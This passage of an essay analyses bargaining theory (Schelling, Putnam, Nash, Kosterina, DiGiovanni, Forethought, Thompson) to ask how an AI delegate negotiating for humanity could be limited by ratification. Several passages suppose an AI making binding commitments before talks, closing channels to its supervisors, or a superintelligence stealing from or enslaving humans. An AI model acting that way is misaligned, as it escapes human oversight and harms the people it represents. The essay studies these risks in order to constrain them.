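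None of this would authorize an AI, or anybody else, to bargain for humanity. The compact is still only an aim, and most countries have no seat of their own in the G20. Burnham's statement that "elected governments serving the public" should shape AI's future is about who should make the rules, not who may make deals for everyone.

If states did adopt the compact, it would be more likely to limit an AI delegate than to empower one. The first part begins by requiring that AI "does what we want", which leaves open who "we" are when people disagree. The requirement that people can step in is clearer. A government could meet it with an AI that drafted agreements for ministers to sign, but much less easily with one that nobody could recall and whose promises took effect at once.

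## Power to bind, or only to propose

Bargaining theory suggests that an AI that can only draft agreements can get better terms than one that can conclude them, although its lack of authority can also leave both sides without a deal. The other side has to wait for an answer, and would probably rather deal with someone who can give one.

### Tied hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how a bargainer can gain by giving up choices. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer can insist that he will go no higher, but the seller knows that the buyer would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. Once the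 seller learns of the bet, he can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

Using an agent with limited authority can also strengthen a bargaining position. If a board of directors authorizes its agent to pay no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the seller gains nothing by arguing with the agent. Likewise, American negotiators are in a firmer position when a law limits what they can concede and Congress has no time to change it. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of a book on game theory, then saw it confirmed during five years of work on foreign aid and military negotiations.

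The tactic works only if the other side knows about the limit and believes it. It may also fail if the seller has already committed to accepting no less than $19,000. A determined seller could also offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, someone bargaining with an AI whose agreements needed ratification might ignore the AI and lobby the ratifiers.

Slow communication adds the danger that both sides will commit to incompatible positions before either hears from the other. In Schelling's example, two people negotiate a sale by letter, and each offer becomes final when its author signs it. If both sign before either letter arrives, neither can change their offer and the sale fails. A message between Earth and Luyten's Star would take about twelve years to arrive, so both sides would have years in which to make this mistake.

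*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling's approach misrepresents the confrontations over Cuba and Vietnam that he used to illustrate it, and that it replaces political insight with technical fixes and military force. This criticism doesn't affect the arithmetic of the house sale, but governments are harder to read than house buyers. Schelling admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether negotiators have bound themselves on purpose.

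### An audience at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) argues that a country's negotiators bargain both with foreign negotiators and with the people at home who must approve the result. He calls the agreements that those people would approve the "win-set". Approval need not mean a formal vote. If labor unions can wreck an austerity program by refusing to cooperate, they are in effect among its ratifiers.

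A large win-set makes a deal more likely, but a small one tends to get better terms if a deal is still possible. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam remarks that a country might gain an advantage by sending "a mere clerk" as its chief negotiator. An AI that could only propose terms would suit that role well, but this advantage is also why diplomats refuse to negotiate with clerks.

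The other side may also doubt that the limit is real. *The Ratification Premium* is part of a body of research on how even democratic leaders get around such constraints, for example by making deals with other elites. Too much doubt about ratification also weakens a negotiator's position. A government may break a promise because its own people reject the agreement, which Putnam calls involuntary defection, and a partner who fears this will demand more in return for signing. Humanity's delegate would have an extreme form of this problem, because nobody knows what eight billion people would ratify.

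Ratification lets people reject a bad deal, but it doesn't guarantee them a vote on every deal they would accept. In 1919, by Putnam's account, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and Senate favored the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, and Britain and France would have accepted those reservations. President Woodrow Wilson would not, and the treaty failed in the Senate. An AI with no power to sign could likewise block a good agreement by never submitting it for ratification. Its principals would therefore need an independent record of the offers it turned down.

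A divided public gives the negotiator still more influence. Putnam describes a case with two possible agreements, A and B. Forty-five percent of people want A but prefer no deal to B, and another 45 percent want B but prefer no deal to A. The remaining 10 percent prefer B but would accept either. Against no deal, A and B would each pass with 55 percent of the vote, so the negotiator decides which 45 percent get an agreement they consider worse than no deal. If the negotiator were an AI, people would keep the final vote, but the AI would make the most important choice, which is whether they vote on A or B.

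### Dividing 100

Suppose humanity and another party are dividing 100 units of something both value, and each gets 20 if talks fail. If our share is *x*, we gain *x* − 20 from a deal and the other side gains 80 − *x*. The mathematician John Nash proposed that reasonable bargainers would choose the division that makes the product of these gains as large as possible:

(*x* − 20)(80 − *x*)

The product is largest at *x* = 50, where it is 30 × 30 = 900. Suppose everyone knows that our ratifiers will reject anything under 60. Among the divisions they would accept, the product is largest at *x* = 60, where it is 40 × 20 = 800, and it falls as our share rises further.

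| Our ratifiers' minimum | Shares we could get in a deal | We get | They get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 to 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 75 | 75 to 80 | 75 | 25 |
| 85 | None | 20 | 20 |

Ratifiers who insist on a higher minimum improve our result until they ask for more than 80, when the other side does better by walking away. The most profitable minimum is therefore just below the level that makes the talks fail. We could manage this risk if we knew exactly what the other side could get without us, but we probably wouldn't.

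Suppose the other side's fallback is equally likely to be 20 or 45, and our ratifiers must set their minimum before anyone knows which. With a minimum of 60, we get 60 half the time and 20 the other half, an average of 40. Without a minimum, the Nash solution gives us 50 or 37.5, an average of 43.75. Insisting on 60 is therefore worse here, and would be better only if the chance of the lower fallback were above about 64 percent.

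A known minimum helps us when it is high, but revealing a low one can reduce our share. Suppose we are dividing 100 units with another side that can make one final offer. Our ratifiers would accept 30, but the other side thinks our minimum is equally likely to be 30 or 50. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when we accept and gets 20 when we refuse, an average of 45. If it offers 50, we certainly accept and it keeps 50, so it offers 50. If we had published our true minimum, it would have offered 30, and we would have received 20 fewer units. Liu's rule-based agent lost its whole gain in much the same way.

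A company can keep the minimum it would accept secret, but a democratic public would have trouble doing so, because people have to discuss what they would accept before they can agree on it, and the other side could read the polls. Like Iceland in the cod example, humanity could announce only that any agreement needs ratification, and then vote only on finished drafts. Publishing a finished draft before sending it would reveal less than publishing a minimum. Even so, an advanced AI on the other side might predict the vote better than our own delegate could.

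The example also treats "us" as a single party. By holding out for 60, our ratifiers risk losing the 30 units that an even split would have added to our fallback, for a chance at 10 more. Putnam notes that families with two incomes should be readier to strike than families that depend on one. Similarly, a majority that could live comfortably without an agreement might risk losing one that other people badly needed.

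### An agent who can sign

*Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) analyzes a model in which the agent, unlike those discussed so far, knows something the principal doesn't, namely how much an agreement would cost to carry out. The other side makes all the offers. Before each one, the principal decides whether to send the agent or negotiate herself, and an agent that is sent can accept on the spot. The agent's interests differ somewhat from the principal's, and it benefits only from deals it makes itself.

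The agent is useful because it accepts a deal only when the cost is low enough, whereas the principal would have to guess whether it is. But she benefits from having an agent only early in the talks.

The principal would do better still if she could commit to using the agent permanently. The other side doesn't know the agent's costs, so if it had to deal only with the agent, it would have to make a generous offer at once. But if it expects the principal to take over eventually, it can offer less and wait. She will then accept terms that leave her, on average, no better off than with no agreement.

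This is a serious argument for giving an AI the power to sign and never taking it back. But the agent in the model has a limited bias that everybody understands. If an AI's aims differed from ours in ways nobody had noticed, a permanent power to sign could do far more harm than better offers would do good. Kosterina also thinks the model fits talks between very unequal powers, because one side makes all the offers.

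She also finds that in talks with delays, the other side does better when the agent's interests are closer to the principal's. She illustrates how the choice of agent matters with the negotiations over Iran's nuclear program, which made little progress while the negotiators' preferences were close to the Supreme Leader's and produced a deal in 2015, after a president more willing to agree had taken over. One case is weak evidence, and it is not a reason to build a disloyal AI. Still, an AI that wants exactly what its principals want will not necessarily get them the best terms.

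For an AI bargaining on behalf of everyone, having to bring drafts back for ratification seems better than having the power to sign them. Humanity may lose part of the gain from a deal by requiring ratification, but it may lose much more from a bad deal that nobody can undo. Letting the AI sign is easier to defend for small, repeated agreements within limits that people have already approved.

### Commitments before the talks

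Even strict ratification may come too late, because an AI could limit humanity's options before the negotiation begins. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) considers two AI agents that want the same resource. Advanced AI systems might be able to make commitments that people can't, for example by letting each other inspect how they will decide.

Each agent eventually commits to a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if talks fail. Bargaining begins when each knows the other's program. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If not, each follows its program's instructions for failed talks, which could mean leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

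A bargaining program can base its demands on the other side's program. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise she accepts no less than 50 percent, and fights if they disagree. If Bob's program yields to anyone who stands firm, Alice gets everything. If Bob has committed to demanding 70 percent, their demands add up to 120 percent and they fight. Bob might have demanded less had he known about Alice's program, but he may have committed before he could find out.

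DiGiovanni therefore does not assume that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither could do better by changing only its own choice. (This is different from Nash's rule for dividing 100.) The agents may be wrong about each other, and they may make commitments one at a time. Before bargaining starts, they can also do more research, develop new ways to commit, or open and close the channels through which they learn about each other. Alice might stop listening so that Bob has no reason to commit to a high demand in the hope of influencing her, but this is risky because Bob might try the same thing.

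Suppose humanity's AI may only propose agreements, which a world vote must approve. Before the talks, it commits to accepting no less than 70 percent and to retaliating if it gets less. The other side's AI has done the same. The talks fail, so there is no agreement to vote on, and a conflict starts even though humanity's AI never exceeded its authority to sign.

Early commitments could also distort any vote that is held. Ratifiers compare a draft with what would happen if they refused it. If refusal would set off a conflict that the AI had already committed to, they might approve terms they would otherwise have rejected.

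A mandate would therefore need to cover what the AI may commit to before the talks and what it may sign at the end. It should specify whether the AI may pass its authority to a successor, adopt a fixed rule for future decisions, or stop receiving messages. Closing a channel to the other side might also close it to the AI's supervisors. The mandate would also need to limit how the AI uses resources, since acausal trade requires no talks.

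A commitment to refuse bad terms is much safer than a commitment to punish the other side for offering them, because refusing means losing the deal, while punishing might start a war. People could also keep control of a refusal rule by making it require their approval for any deal. A threat is harder to control, because the other side has less reason to believe it if people can cancel it whenever they like.

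Some of these commitments might come from the AI's developer. DiGiovanni's examples of partial commitments include writing norms of impartial bargaining into a model's specification, the document that describes how it should behave. Impartiality is reasonable to ask for, but a company could write it in before anyone had given the AI a mandate, which would fix part of humanity's bargaining position. This is an inference from DiGiovanni's model, which leaves out developers' strategic choices.

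He also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. He doesn't expect relaxing these assumptions to greatly change which remedies for conflict look most promising. But private information is a large part of the problem for a public with a secret minimum. The model also has only two agents. Their programs may take account of third parties that are watching, but third parties who live where a conflict would take place cannot accept or refuse either program.

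### Agreements before advanced AI

Governments and individuals might also want to make binding agreements before advanced AI arrives. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that waiting to understand the consequences better, as many people favor, would rule out some deals. These deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out, just as a homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes.

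The main example concerns the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress. Each controls 10 units of resources and thinks it has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both care about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On that scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0. The gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer an agreement that gave them 5,000 each.

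If the chance of an American victory is *p*, the United States needs at least 10⁴ᵖ units to give up the gamble, and China needs at least 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. Whatever remains of the 10,000 is the surplus from a deal.

| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal | Share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 98% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 60% |
| 99% | 879 | 9% |

Waiting reduces the expected surplus. Suppose the odds are even today, but next year both sides will learn that one of them has a 90 percent chance, and each is equally likely to be the one ahead. The surplus will then be 60 percent instead of 98, whichever side is ahead. Forethought shows that waiting reduces the expected surplus from any starting odds, provided both sides share the same information and update on it correctly.

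The figures depend on how quickly extra resources lose value as a government gets more of them. A government that valued every unit equally would be indifferent between the gamble and an even split. Real governments may also disagree about the odds, and one that is sure it will win has less reason to share.

Enforcing an agreement is harder than agreeing on a division, because a side that pulls ahead has a strong incentive to break it. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by a single betrayal, or put AI systems in charge of retaliation. They might also jointly build an impartial military run by AI. These methods are untested, and a mistake in an AI that nobody could overrule might be worse than a broken treaty. An agreement that expired after 20 years would limit the damage, though both sides might race for a stronger position before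 renegotiating it.

Forethought worries most that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. Individuals could do much the same with claims to resources in space if they were allowed to sell them. Forethought considers capping the share of their future resources that people could stake, perhaps at 10 percent, testing whether they understand the deal, and letting a later AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. It concludes that allowing some early deals with such protections would be much better than allowing none.

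The basic case for these deals is that everyone involved expects to benefit and "nobody else is hurt". The second claim is doubtful when two governments divide the future. In the example, the United States and China share all 10,000 units, but about four-fifths of the world's people live in other countries. Those people might get nothing from a race either, and they could benefit from avoiding a war. But this does not mean they have agreed to the division, especially if it includes resources in space, whose exploration the Outer Space Treaty calls the province of all mankind. An army built to enforce the division would affect them whether or not they joined the agreement.

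Based on Forethought's figures, a fairer agreement seems possible. At even odds, each power needs only a little more than 100 units to prefer a deal. They could keep 500 units each, reserve 9,000 for everyone else, and still do much better than by gambling. Other countries and future generations would need representatives to negotiate for that share. Consulting them would take time, and the surplus might shrink meanwhile, but at even odds it is so large that a reasonable delay would probably be worthwhile.

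### Bargaining with a superintelligence

The other party might be a superintelligence. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks when a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare would trade with people instead of robbing them. In the paper's scenario, it wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. It can buy or steal the zinc, and humans then decide whether to punish it, for example by cutting its electricity or computing power.

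In this basic model, the superintelligence trades only if it believes that humans would punish theft. The punishment has to leave it worse off than trading would, and humans must prefer punishing to accepting the loss. Suppose humans would lose 10 by accepting a theft and 6 by punishing it. They would punish it, so the superintelligence trades. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, they would accept the theft, so the superintelligence steals. Humans could prevent this by committing to punish theft however much they would lose, but they would then lose 15 if the superintelligence stole anyway.

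Thompson then supposes that humans are too weak to punish the superintelligence. If they can flee to a rival superintelligence, it may take less so that they stay. If they can't flee but it is patient, it may tax them at a level that keeps them producing. If it has only one chance to take anything, people can choose to produce only what they need to live on. It can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so it may pay them in advance to produce it. Only this third case involves trade.

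These results are less comforting than Thompson's tone suggests. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and he accepts that a patient one might enslave people and keep them healthy because healthy slaves produce more. But a patient system would also have good reason to invest in machines that could replace human workers. Once it had them, people could gain little by threatening to stop work.

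Thompson treats humanity as one player that decides whether to punish, flee or withhold its work. Suppose the superintelligence steals zinc from Peru, costing Peru 10 and the United States 1. Only the United States can punish the theft, at a cost of 6. Humanity as a whole would gain from the punishment, but the United States would lose, so the threat isn't credible unless other countries share the cost. If they did, the United States could protect Peru or demand concessions from it first. A worldwide refusal to produce would raise the same issue of consent, because it would most harm people who depend on food grown by others, and they might reasonably prefer to accept the theft.
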